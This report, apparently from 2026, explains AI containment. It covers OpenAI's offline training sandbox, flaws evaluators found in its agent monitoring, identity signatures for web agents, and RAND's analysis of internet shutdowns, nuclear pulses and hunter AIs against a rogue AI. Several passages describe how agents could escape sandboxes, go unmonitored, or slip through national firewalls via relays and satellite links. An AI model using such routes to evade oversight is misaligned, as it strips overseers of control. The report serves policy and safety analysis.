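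OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which models can practise searching and using applications. This is similar to the worm researchers' proxy, but on a far larger scale. Agents still have browsers and programming tools, and can talk only to other agents that OpenAI has approved.

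The isolation is incomplete because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environment, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection. OpenAI says it has since installed fixes and tightened the network rules, and that the testers found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether there were routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect.

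OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. Smaller laboratories that rely on the same software also get a stronger sandbox, without paying for the work of finding the flaws.

Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the live web about two weeks before OpenAI announced its change. It has also disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie.

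### What isolation costs

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complains in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* that people constantly ask him why the laboratories don't simply unplug the models. Thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models train, and this work needs many different tools and data sources. Each change can open an unintended connection. He still thinks the problem can be solved.

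Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has considered cutting whole data centres off from the internet, which would require research teams to work on site. He doubts that the extra safety would justify the burden, especially for a company that did it alone. OpenAI's offline world is a compromise in which staff can still work remotely but the models have no live internet access.

For training, the loss of usefulness seems bearable, since OpenAI says that neither training nor most testing requires the internet. But a stored copy of the web is incomplete, and a task becomes impossible if the necessary page is missing. OpenAI's trouble in May began with such a task. Developers who build an offline environment therefore have to check that agents can do their tasks inside it, or give them an acceptable way to report that they can't.

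Customers' agents can't be kept offline, because people want them to book real trains. Sandboxing is therefore weakest after release, which is when the permission layer matters most. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company relies heavily on sandboxes during training and more on the model's own behaviour and system-level controls after release. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and the paper concludes from the July attack that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone".

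OpenAI had already tried something similar with its own employees. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, then restored limited access with more monitoring and more control for users.

### Who checks the walls

On 28 September OpenAI called for developers to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, these documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Operators of other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power, already have to produce them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard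 to make them as rigorous for AI.

The central claim of a safety case for a sandbox might be that no single fault gives an agent access to the internet. The developer would have to list every connection that leaves the sandbox, disable each layer in turn and show that the others still contain the agent. It would also have to state how quickly somebody would notice a breach and which risks remain. Guan and colleagues' account of their own containment comes fairly close, because it explains the purpose of each layer and lists the remaining weaknesses. OpenAI has included attacks by its own strongest models in its safety cases. Such a test might have prevented the breach if it had covered the faulty setting before 20 September.

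The value of a safety case depends on who can reject it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies are less independent of the company than an aviation regulator is of an airline.

METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its AI monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's programming agents to act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

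The review shows why outside checks are worth having, since two people found serious flaws in three weeks. It provides little evidence about the present sandbox, because the researchers studied the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, three months before OpenAI described the offline world. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

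On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
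- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

All of this is useful, but none of these assignments primarily tests the sandbox. An outside team could fill this gap by trying to escape the sandbox, with permission and under supervision.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of a September promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The assessors instead get whatever access they and OpenAI agree is necessary for each study. Apollo's terms on redaction are better than those of the summer review. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the deletions affect its conclusions.

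OpenAI links the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September. The accord is voluntary, so a company could leave if it found containment too slow or expensive. California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

A lawsuit can put pressure on a company with an office, a bank account and a reputation, but not on a criminal who runs an open-weight model without a sandbox.

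## Identity checks for AI agents on the web

A criminal can run an agent without a sandbox but can't force other people's websites to serve it. One proposal is therefore that sites admit only agents that can show who is responsible for them.

A bot is a program that visits websites automatically, such as a search engine's crawler or an AI agent booking a flight. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 57.4% of web requests come from machines. The share varies by site, and *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites a figure of about 35% for Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia.

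Sites currently recognise bots by two weak signs. Each request contains a line naming the program that sent it, and anyone can type "Google" there. It also comes from a numerical address, which is harder to fake but often shared. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, points out that a site that blocks an address also blocks everyone else who uses it, now or later. People it blocks by mistake don't learn why or what they could do about it.

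### Signing a request

Web Bot Auth replaces these signs with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the current draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic between many websites and their visitors, and Major works at Google.

The scheme uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers that belong together. The operator of an agent keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everybody. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key confirms, and the check fails if anyone changes a signed part of the message. Suppose a travel company's agent wants to buy a train ticket:

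1. The travel company puts its public key in a file at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software adds a signature to every request it sends to the railway's site, together with the address of the key file, the time of signing and an expiry time. The signature has to cover at least the name of the railway's site and the address of the key file.
3. The railway downloads the key file, or uses a recent copy, and checks the signature.
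4. The railway applies its own rules. It might show timetables to any agent, sell tickets only to agents it recognises, and slow down one that sends a thousand requests a minute.

The travel company doesn't need to register with the railway or anyone else. It can also replace its key without losing its reputation, because the railway identifies the company by the address of the file, not by the key.

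Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish a wrong signature from one they couldn't check, for example because the travel company's server was down. Otherwise an outage would make an honest agent look like a forger.

If a signature covers only the minimum, someone who intercepts the request can attach the same signature to a different request to the same site until that signature expires. In the August version of the draft, Meunier and Major recommended an expiry of no more than 24 hours and suggested that careful operators also sign the page address and the type of request.

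### What the railway learns

According to Meunier and Major, the signature proves only that the signer held a key published at a particular web address, not who operates the agent. If the address is agent.bot.goog, which Google uses for its agents, the railway can reasonably conclude that Google is responsible for the request. If somebody registered the domain this morning, the signature only lets the railway recognise the same party next time, and that party can avoid recognition by switching to another domain.

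*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators also publish a card stating the agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. This would help a railway find out whom to email about a fault. But operators fill in the card themselves, so a fraudster can enter false details that look convincing.

The signature also doesn't show that the agent will behave well. A respectable company's agent can still make mistakes or be manipulated through prompt injection. The scheme wouldn't have helped Hugging Face identify whose agents were attacking it in July. The software around a model adds the signature, so agents that run their own code, as those did, can leave it out.

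Some companies nevertheless treat a verified name as a reason to trust an agent. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced that its firewall for websites would automatically allow AI agents with a valid signature. Cloudflare has become more careful. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes its system for repeatedly checking whether the bots on its verified list obey the sites they visit, for example by slowing down when a site tells them to. This is the better approach, because past behaviour is a better guide to whether a bot can be trusted than its name. But it makes Cloudflare the judge of that behaviour, as its critics have noted.

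### Late 2026: a draft with powerful friends

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the scheme in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the group was supposed to submit finished specifications for approval by April 2026. It did not adopt its first draft until September. In late November, specification.website's developer guide *Web Bot Auth* still described the scheme as optional, with few programs able to check signatures.

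The companies behind Web Bot Auth matter more than the number of programs that use it. Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai, which filter traffic for many websites, all support it. Google announced in May that some of its agents were starting to sign their requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* warns site owners that only some requests are signed and advises them to keep using the older checks as well. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, reports that OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests and that the shopping platform Shopify gives signed bots higher limits.

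So a site that refused every unsigned agent today would turn away part of Google's own traffic.

### An ID for each agent

A signature from a large AI company identifies the service but not which of its many agents sent the request, or for whom. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that this matters more for agents than for crawlers because a crawler works for the company that runs it, whereas an agent works for whichever customer gave it the task. If one customer uses a popular agent to try stolen passwords on a site, the site can only block all of the agent's customers or none of them.

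In November, Cloudflare proposed that an agent's provider send a code that stands for the customer's account, so that a site could block that account alone (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A coalition, whose members Cloudflare hasn't named, is taking agent identity to the IETF. The existing working group's charter excludes authenticating the person behind an agent, so the coalition will presumably need a new charter or another group.

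Before the web companies made their proposals, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and several co-authors proposed a more ambitious system. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The researchers compare this to aviation, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and leads to information about all aircraft of that type. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how such an ID could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

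*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also covers agents that start other agents. Suppose someone tells an agent to buy concert tickets, and it starts 50 sub-agents that each buy four. To the box office, they look like 50 separate customers. If the sub-agents' IDs led back to the original agent, the box office could apply its limit of four tickets to all of them together. After an accident, investigators could also find out which agent caused it and stop that agent.

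It is hard to make an agent's ID meaningful outside the company that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one service, much like a staff number, from global ones that others can use, much like a passport number. A global ID should lead back to the agent's home service, which can confirm that the agent exists.

An ID system also creates new risks. Attackers can steal IDs or use them to identify a particular agent and its user. If an ID reveals which model the agent runs on, for instance, they can choose attacks suited to that model.

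### Proving that a visitor is human

A site could also ask people to prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way for them to do this without revealing their names. An issuer first confirms that an applicant is a real person, perhaps by checking documents or scanning her iris, and gives her a digital credential. When a website asks, her device proves that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

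Limiting each person to one credential, and each credential to one account per website, works quite well against one person who pretends to be ten thousand, because he needs credentials from ten thousand real people. It works less well against a single malicious agent, because its human owner can lend it his own credential or one he has bought or stolen.

Many people also want an agent to act for them, and a blind person may rely on software that reads pages in an unusual way. Cloudflare argues that sites should worry more about what a visitor intends and does than whether it is human, since they welcome some bots and not all people. That is true, but a site can check a signature much more easily than a visitor's intentions.

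### Ten thousand alarms

A malicious agent will either leave its requests unsigned or sign them with a meaningless name, and it can also pass itself off as an ordinary browser. Web Bot Auth becomes a barrier only if sites refuse or restrict unsigned visitors, who include nearly every person using a browser. Meunier and Major insist that a site cannot infer from a missing signature whether the visitor is a machine or has something to hide. The IETF group's charter leaves it to others to distinguish unsigned bots from people.

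In practice, a site has to guess from behaviour which unsigned visitors are bots and demand identification only from those. A visitor who opens 300 pages a minute is easy to spot, but an agent that browses slowly and imitates a shopper is much harder to detect. Because malicious visits are rare, even a very good detector can flag more legitimate visitors than malicious ones.

Suppose 100 of a site's million sessions are malicious. Its detector catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are made up, and the detector is probably better than most.

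| Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that an alarm is right is

*95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%,*

or fewer than one in 100. A detector that catches all 100 would hardly improve this, because nearly all the alarms come from the harmless sessions. Reducing the false alarms helps far more. If the detector wrongly flagged only one harmless session in 10,000, about half of its alarms would be right.

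The harm from false alarms therefore depends heavily on how the site responds to an alarm. If it asks the visitor to solve a 30-second puzzle, honest people spend about 83 hours in total on false alarms, which is a nuisance but perhaps a tolerable one. If it closes the visitor's account, it punishes almost 10,000 innocent people to stop 95 sessions.

Signatures can make the guessing a little easier. If 400,000 of the harmless sessions came from agents with a known signature, and the site exempted them, about 6,000 false alarms would remain and one alarm in 64 would be correct. The gain might be larger in practice, since honest agents are the visitors most likely to look like bots. But the site would then miss any harm the signed agents do.

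Sites can also discourage signing by accident. In *Your site, your rules* (2026), Cloudflare sorted AI traffic into search, agents and the collection of training data. Since 15 September, its default for websites newly joining its network has been to block agents and training bots from pages with advertisements, because the owners want people to see the advertisements. An agent that identifies itself is now blocked from these pages, while one that successfully imitates a browser gets in. The owners have a fair claim to their income, but signing is voluntary, so the scheme has to offer some benefit to those who sign.

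### Anonymity and its price

Meunier and Major admit that the scheme deliberately reduces anonymity, but they argue that it identifies services, not people. Their August version forbade operators to tie a key to a specific individual, while the September version only advised against it. Their argument works for the millions of customers who share one company's agent, but works badly for someone who runs her own agent from her own domain, because every site she visits would receive the same name. Adding a code for each customer's account would extend the problem to everyone else, unless the code differed from site to site. People who expect someone to keep such records may avoid reading about an illness or a trade union, much as people conform under police surveillance.

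Rescorla and Barnes propose a way to keep bots anonymous. An organisation they call an anchor first vets the bot's operator, for instance by checking that it is a registered company. The bot can then prove to any site that some anchor has approved it, without revealing which bot it is. The proof includes a code computed from the site's name and the current period. If the bot returns in the same period for a second allowance of requests, its code is the same, so the site can detect the repeat. Other sites receive different codes, so sites can't use them to link the bot's visits.

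| What a site may want to do | Signature with a known name | Anonymous credential |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how many requests each bot makes | Yes | Yes |
| Admit only bots that meet a condition | Yes, if it knows the operator | Yes, if the anchor checks it |
| Block one particular bot | Yes | No |
| Review what one bot did | Yes | No |

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their design makes it harder for a site to spot patterns of misuse, such as the testing of stolen passwords, and that a bad operator can collect several credentials if registration is cheap. They also note that the design has had little security analysis. An anonymous limit seems sufficient for reading public pages, where the main problem is too many requests, but a bank will want to know which agent took money from an account.

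### Who keeps the gate

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praises the signatures but objects that the current implementation makes Cloudflare both the arbiter and the entrance to the web for agents. The working group also saw this danger. An early *DRAFT Charter* said the design should not introduce new "choke points", and the approved charter asks the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

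The standard doesn't require a gatekeeper, since operators publish their own keys and a site can check them with free software. But specification.website expects most sites to get signature checks from the company that already delivers their pages. A bakery with a website won't write its own rules for AI agents, so it will keep whatever default that company chose. Cloudflare's September change shows how much effect such a default can have. Where a customer has chosen to block training, the change also blocks crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, including Google's, which puts pressure on Google that few companies can apply.

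Anonymous credentials might not spread this power more widely either. Rescorla and Barnes expect that bots wouldn't bother to register with a small site that does its own vetting, but a large network company could run its own scheme.

Identity checks could also harm newcomers and researchers. Nottingham reports a concern that all bots might eventually have to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new ones. Some people also see bots as a check on powerful websites. A researcher testing whether a shop charges more in poor districts can't identify herself first, because the shop could show her different prices. But anonymity also protects a competitor copying the shop's whole catalogue, and the shop can't easily tell the competitor from the researcher.

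Signatures do help small operators, however. Without one, a bot that runs on rented computers loses its reputation whenever its IP address changes, and it is also penalised for what others at nearby addresses do. A signature lets the bot keep its reputation when its address changes, which until now has been easier for companies that own their addresses.

An agent's good reputation also gives thieves a reason to steal its key. Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove it from the key file, but sites may still be using an older copy. In their draft's example, sites may keep the copy for 24 hours, so a thief could use the key for another day after the operator notices the theft. The thief could profit during that time by getting past firewalls that automatically admit agents with that name.

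### At the door or at the till

Supporters of such checks often cite email as a precedent. Justin Philip Flores writes in CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* that a handful of large mail providers demanded proof of where messages came from, and everyone else complied because they wanted their mail to arrive. Flores is arguing for checks on what AI models send to their users, and he declares an interest as the author of a proposed standard. But the mechanism would be the same for agents. If a few large shops and network companies required signatures, honest operators would soon provide them.

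Email also shows the limits of identity checks. Spammers can register domains and pass the sender checks, so providers still have to filter what arrives. The checks made it harder to impersonate a bank and easier to recognise senders with a history of spam, and Web Bot Auth can do roughly the same for agents. Criminals will look for services that don't check identity, just as they will look for cloud companies that don't check their customers.

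Sites can limit identity checks to certain actions. Chan considers IDs most warranted where an AI system can have a large effect, such as when it makes a payment or contacts a real person. Visa and Mastercard are developing schemes to verify shopping agents, according to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*. The railway could let any visitor read the timetable but require identification to buy a ticket.

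This would also make it much easier to guess which sessions are malicious. Suppose that only 20,000 of the million sessions get as far as buying a ticket, including all 100 malicious ones, because their purpose is to use stolen cards. The same detector now produces 199 false alarms instead of 9,999, and nearly one alarm in three is correct. A clerk could review all 294 alarms before anyone loses a ticket.

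## Internet shutdown and other last-resort measures

Identity checks protect only the websites that use them. They would not stop a rogue AI already running on computers all over the world. People have suggested far more drastic responses to that emergency, including switching off the internet and detonating nuclear weapons in space.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, says in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people propose "wild options" for stopping a rogue AI without considering whether they would work. He examined three of them for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): an internet shutdown, nuclear electromagnetic pulses, and AI systems built to fight other AI. He chose them because they could reach the whole world and the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. He left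 out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he considers them important.

He has in mind an AI that can survive without human maintenance and is about to cause a catastrophe. No incident in 2026 came close to that. The models behind the July attack ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and AI worms are known to have spread only through test networks.

### Three ways to switch off the internet

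The internet has no main switch, so a shutdown would have to attack something that nearly all of it depends on.

One possible way to shut down the internet is through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. A few very large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, run the backbone that connects the other networks. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

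The American government would have to control almost all of these companies at the same time. Nobody publishes a definitive list of them, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. If just the American companies complied, the country might cut itself off while the AI kept running elsewhere. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically.

An attack on BGP's security would need fewer accomplices. BGPSec, an extension of the protocol, lets networks check digital signatures on announcements, and the certificates behind those signatures trace back to five regional registries. Someone with the right keys could revoke a Tier 1 provider's certificate, and every network that uses BGPSec would reject that provider's announcements. But few networks use BGPSec. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing security scheme, only 15% had reviewed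 or tested an early version.

Disabling name lookup looks easier. The Domain Name System starts from 13 root servers, and only 12 organisations run these and their nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If all 12 shut their servers down, most people would notice little at first, because other servers store recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

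Shutting down the domain name system would probably hurt the defenders more than a capable AI. Domain names exist for people's convenience, and a program can store numerical addresses and use them directly. An AI that had prepared for the shutdown could therefore keep communicating while hospitals lost contact with their suppliers.

Disconnecting the cables would affect both people and machines. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Traffic is spread very unevenly among them. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50 to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 went through the data centres of a single county in Virginia. That figure is old and hard to check, but he is probably right that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic.

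Disconnecting the internet completely would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and even then satellites and the private links between large technology companies would remain. If an AI had only one satellite link that carried 10 megabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model over it would take about nine days, but a page of instructions would arrive in well under a second. A partial shutdown would therefore slow the spread of new copies far more than it would prevent existing copies from coordinating.

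Even a perfect internet shutdown would leave every copy of a malicious AI model in place. The shutdown would stop a model split across television boxes in different homes, but one inside a single data centre would keep running. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and Vermeer points out that they would have to organise the search without the internet. They also couldn't send out security updates.

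### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

Vermeer concentrates on the earliest and fastest part of the pulse, which induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At the usual maximum of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna picks up

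*50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,*

enough to destroy small components connected to it. Inside a windowless building with metal walls, the field is ten times weaker and the same antenna picks up only 50 volts.

For the pulse to be a sensible weapon against an AI, Vermeer argues, four assumptions must all hold:

1. It damages enough of the equipment on which the AI depends.
2. The United States has enough suitable warheads, and the means to deliver them.
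3. It harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers don't respond with their own weapons.

The number of warheads is mostly a matter of geometry. To come near the maximum strength on the ground, a weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. Its pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but exceeds three-quarters of the maximum only within about 100,000, a circle with a radius of some 180 kilometres. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, and Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover it. For a tenth of the world's land, the number is

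*10% × 150 million km² / 100,000 km² = 150.*

The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which then needs an unknown amount of time to recover before another pulse will work properly.

Nobody can find out how much protection real buildings offer without setting off an electromagnetic pulse. Large computing centres may well be among the better shielded buildings, while long power lines are especially exposed. An attack might therefore black out a city but leave the computers in a nearby data centre undamaged and running until their backup generators ran out of fuel.

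The assumptions also conflict. If the authorities know where the AI is running, they can cut off the power there instead. If they don't know, they need so many explosions that they will wreck much of the equipment people would need afterwards. Dozens of American warheads heading for space would also look to Russia or China like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, which seems to understate these problems.

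### AI that fights AI

Vermeer thinks that specialised AI is more likely to work than the other options, though he calls it highly speculative. He describes two designs.

"Digital vermin" would break into computers, copy themselves and fill the processors with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less computing power. They could do this without identifying the rogue AI, as long as they reached the machines and stayed there. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

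Vermin would have to change their own code to keep up with a rogue AI that was trying to remove them. Their makers could build in a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the AI might find it and use it first. Vermeer treats the switch as desirable but optional, because stopping the AI could matter more than removing the vermin afterward. Treating it as optional makes sense only if human survival is at stake. In any smaller crisis, an unstoppable program that rewrites itself to take over computers could easily be worse than the original problem.

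If people restrict what the hunter may do, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent, but if they don't, they may end up with two rogue AIs. Vermeer suggests that more computing power might make up for the restrictions. A rogue AI would have to steal it from many scattered devices, whereas governments and companies could give the hunter whole data centres.

A much simpler attempt of this kind went badly. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed the harmful Blaster worm from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms used to get in. Blaster was a simple program that did nothing to resist removal, but Welchia still disrupted several large networks, including the US Navy's, because it produced so much traffic while searching for more computers.

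Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by deploying the hunter AIs and then shutting down parts of the internet to keep the rogue AI from spreading again. The timing would be difficult, because a shutdown would also cut the hunter AIs off from the data centres that were supposed to give them their advantage.

### What China's filter lets through

A government that can't shut down the whole internet could try to isolate its own part. Several governments already have systems for this, though they built them to control people.

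China's Great Firewall inspects traffic entering and leaving the country. It gives false answers when a computer looks up a banned name, and it breaks off connections that contain banned names or words. People usually get around such a filter by disguising their traffic and sending it to a relay outside the censor's reach, as *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) explains. In China, selling access to relays has become a business, and the companies that do it are popularly called "airports", hence the title of *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026).

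Blocking the relays also blocks innocent traffic. Since 2021, China's filter has looked for connections that resemble random data, a common disguise. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu et al., 2023) works out the filter's rules and estimates that they would block about 0.6% of normal traffic if China applied them everywhere. It also finds that China applies them only to some connections, which presumably keeps the disruption tolerable.

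An AI agent could use the same relays that people in China use to get around internet filters. It could probably also write new code to disguise its traffic when the filter began blocking the old disguise. Criminals already use agents for similar work, to evade antivirus software.

### Iran's 86 days

Iran went much further in 2026 and blocked nearly everything, which it could do because almost all its foreign traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that international traffic fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours on 8 January, during mass protests. Access began to return later that month, but the government cut it off again when the United States and Israel attacked at the end of February. That shutdown lasted until 26 May, which *A Multi-Perspective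 Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) counts as 86 days.

In 2019 Iran withdrew many of its routes. This time the state company left most of them in place and discarded the packets at its gateway, so 80 to 88% of the country's address blocks still appeared in the world's routing tables. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) explains that with this method the government could still let chosen people and organisations through. Egypt, by contrast, became completely unreachable in its 2011 shutdown, according to the network monitoring company Kentik.

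Iran's internet shutdown was very effective as a blockade. Internet-wide scanning found only 10,000 to 11,000 Iranian machines, down from about 935,000. Mint's *The longest internet blackout in history Is crippling Iran’s economy* reports that NetBlocks, a group that tracks shutdowns, put connectivity at 1 to 2% of capacity for weeks.

But some connections remained:

- Approved institutions stayed online, and businesses and academics could later buy access through a scheme called Internet Pro.
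- Some Iranian networks had connections through foreign companies that never passed through the state gateway.
- Some people used Starlink, a satellite internet service. During the January shutdown the government jammed it, and between 30 and 80% of the data packets got lost in the affected areas, according to the Cypriot newspaper Philenews. That can ruin a video call, but a program can keep resending a short message until it arrives.

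An AI could get out through any of these. For instance, an agent that had taken over a computer at an approved company would have had that company's access to the global internet.

The most important gap for containment is the domestic network that Iran has spent years building to keep banks and government services running when the border is closed. Traffic between two computers inside Iran doesn't have to cross the border, so the border filter can't stop it. A model on a server in Tehran could go on attacking other Iranian machines for as long as the domestic network and the electricity lasted. The authorities did cut this network, along with landlines, in the first phase of the January shutdown, but it is normally meant to stay on.

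A national firewall cannot keep out an open-weight model that has already been downloaded inside the country, and anyone can carry other models across the border on a pocket-sized terabyte disk. At best, a firewall can delay the arrival of new models and cut off the people or machines that direct an agent from abroad.

If several countries agreed to disconnect, they would have trouble checking on each other. Anyone who looked only at Iran's routes would have missed both shutdowns. After each restoration, scans overstated how many machines were online, finding about 3.6 times as many as before the protests. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to gateway equipment that was replying for machines that didn't exist.

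### What a shutdown costs

Afshin Kolahi, who heads a commission of Iran's chamber of commerce, put the internet shutdown's direct losses at $30–40 million a day and its indirect losses at $70–80 million, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Obustava interneta dodatno otežava život Irancima usred rata*. He also said the country was losing the equivalent of four $20 million bridges a day, or $80 million, so the $70–80 million figure may already include the direct losses. If so, 86 days of shutdown cost Iran between $6 billion and $7 billion. The war was also damaging the economy, and nobody can separate the two effects precisely.

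The shutdown also kept people from getting their medical records or telling their families where they were, and many got news of the bombing only from sources aligned with the government. Kolahi warned that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small businesses that rely on the internet could lose their jobs.

A worldwide figure can only be a rough guess. Iran's economy produces very roughly $1 billion a day, so a daily cost of $80 million is about 8% of its output. The world produces some $300 billion a day, so the same share would be $24 billion a day, or about $340 billion over two weeks. The true cost would surely be higher, because Iran kept its domestic network running most of the time and richer countries depend more on the internet.

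Service also takes time to return to normal. Cloudflare found that traffic was at only 40% of its earlier level when access began to come back in May. In December, *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026) still described restrictions, high prices and a lucrative black market in tools for getting round the filter. Novak writes for a site that opposes the government, but it is not surprising that a state that has built such a filtering system continues to use it.

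A government could misuse a national internet off switch for political ends, even if the switch was meant for AI. Iran's government justified its internet shutdown in June 2025 as a defence against Israeli cyberattacks. Another government could just as easily blame a rogue AI, and citizens would find it hard to check the claim without internet access.

### Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers and ladder

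Vermeer concludes that governments have no reliable way to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide, and that they should plan together before they need to. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) outlines such a plan. Ross Gruetzemacher, who works at Wichita State University, was one of the reviewers of Vermeer's paper, so the two sources aren't entirely independent.

Gruetzemacher first asks whether an AI system is actively working against people. If several trading programs react to each other so quickly that they unintentionally cause a crash, he calls it an accidental loss of control. Breaking the connection between the programs stops it, so an automatic circuit-breaker is the right tool. American stock exchanges already have one, which halts trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. Nuclear reactors and power grids have similar devices.

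An adversarial AI adapts to what people do, so it might wait for a circuit-breaker to reset and then continue. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to respond in deliberate steps, each needing approval from a higher level than the last, and to keep every measure in place until they have verified that the AI is no longer a threat. He borrows the idea from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy.

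In both cases, the response should match the severity of the incident:

| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre affected | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders, division of the national network, limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, joint action by several countries |
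| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries, disconnection across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

Class 0 is by far the most relevant to what has happened to date. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms is close to a circuit-breaker of this kind. Gruetzemacher is right that companies could introduce such circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty.

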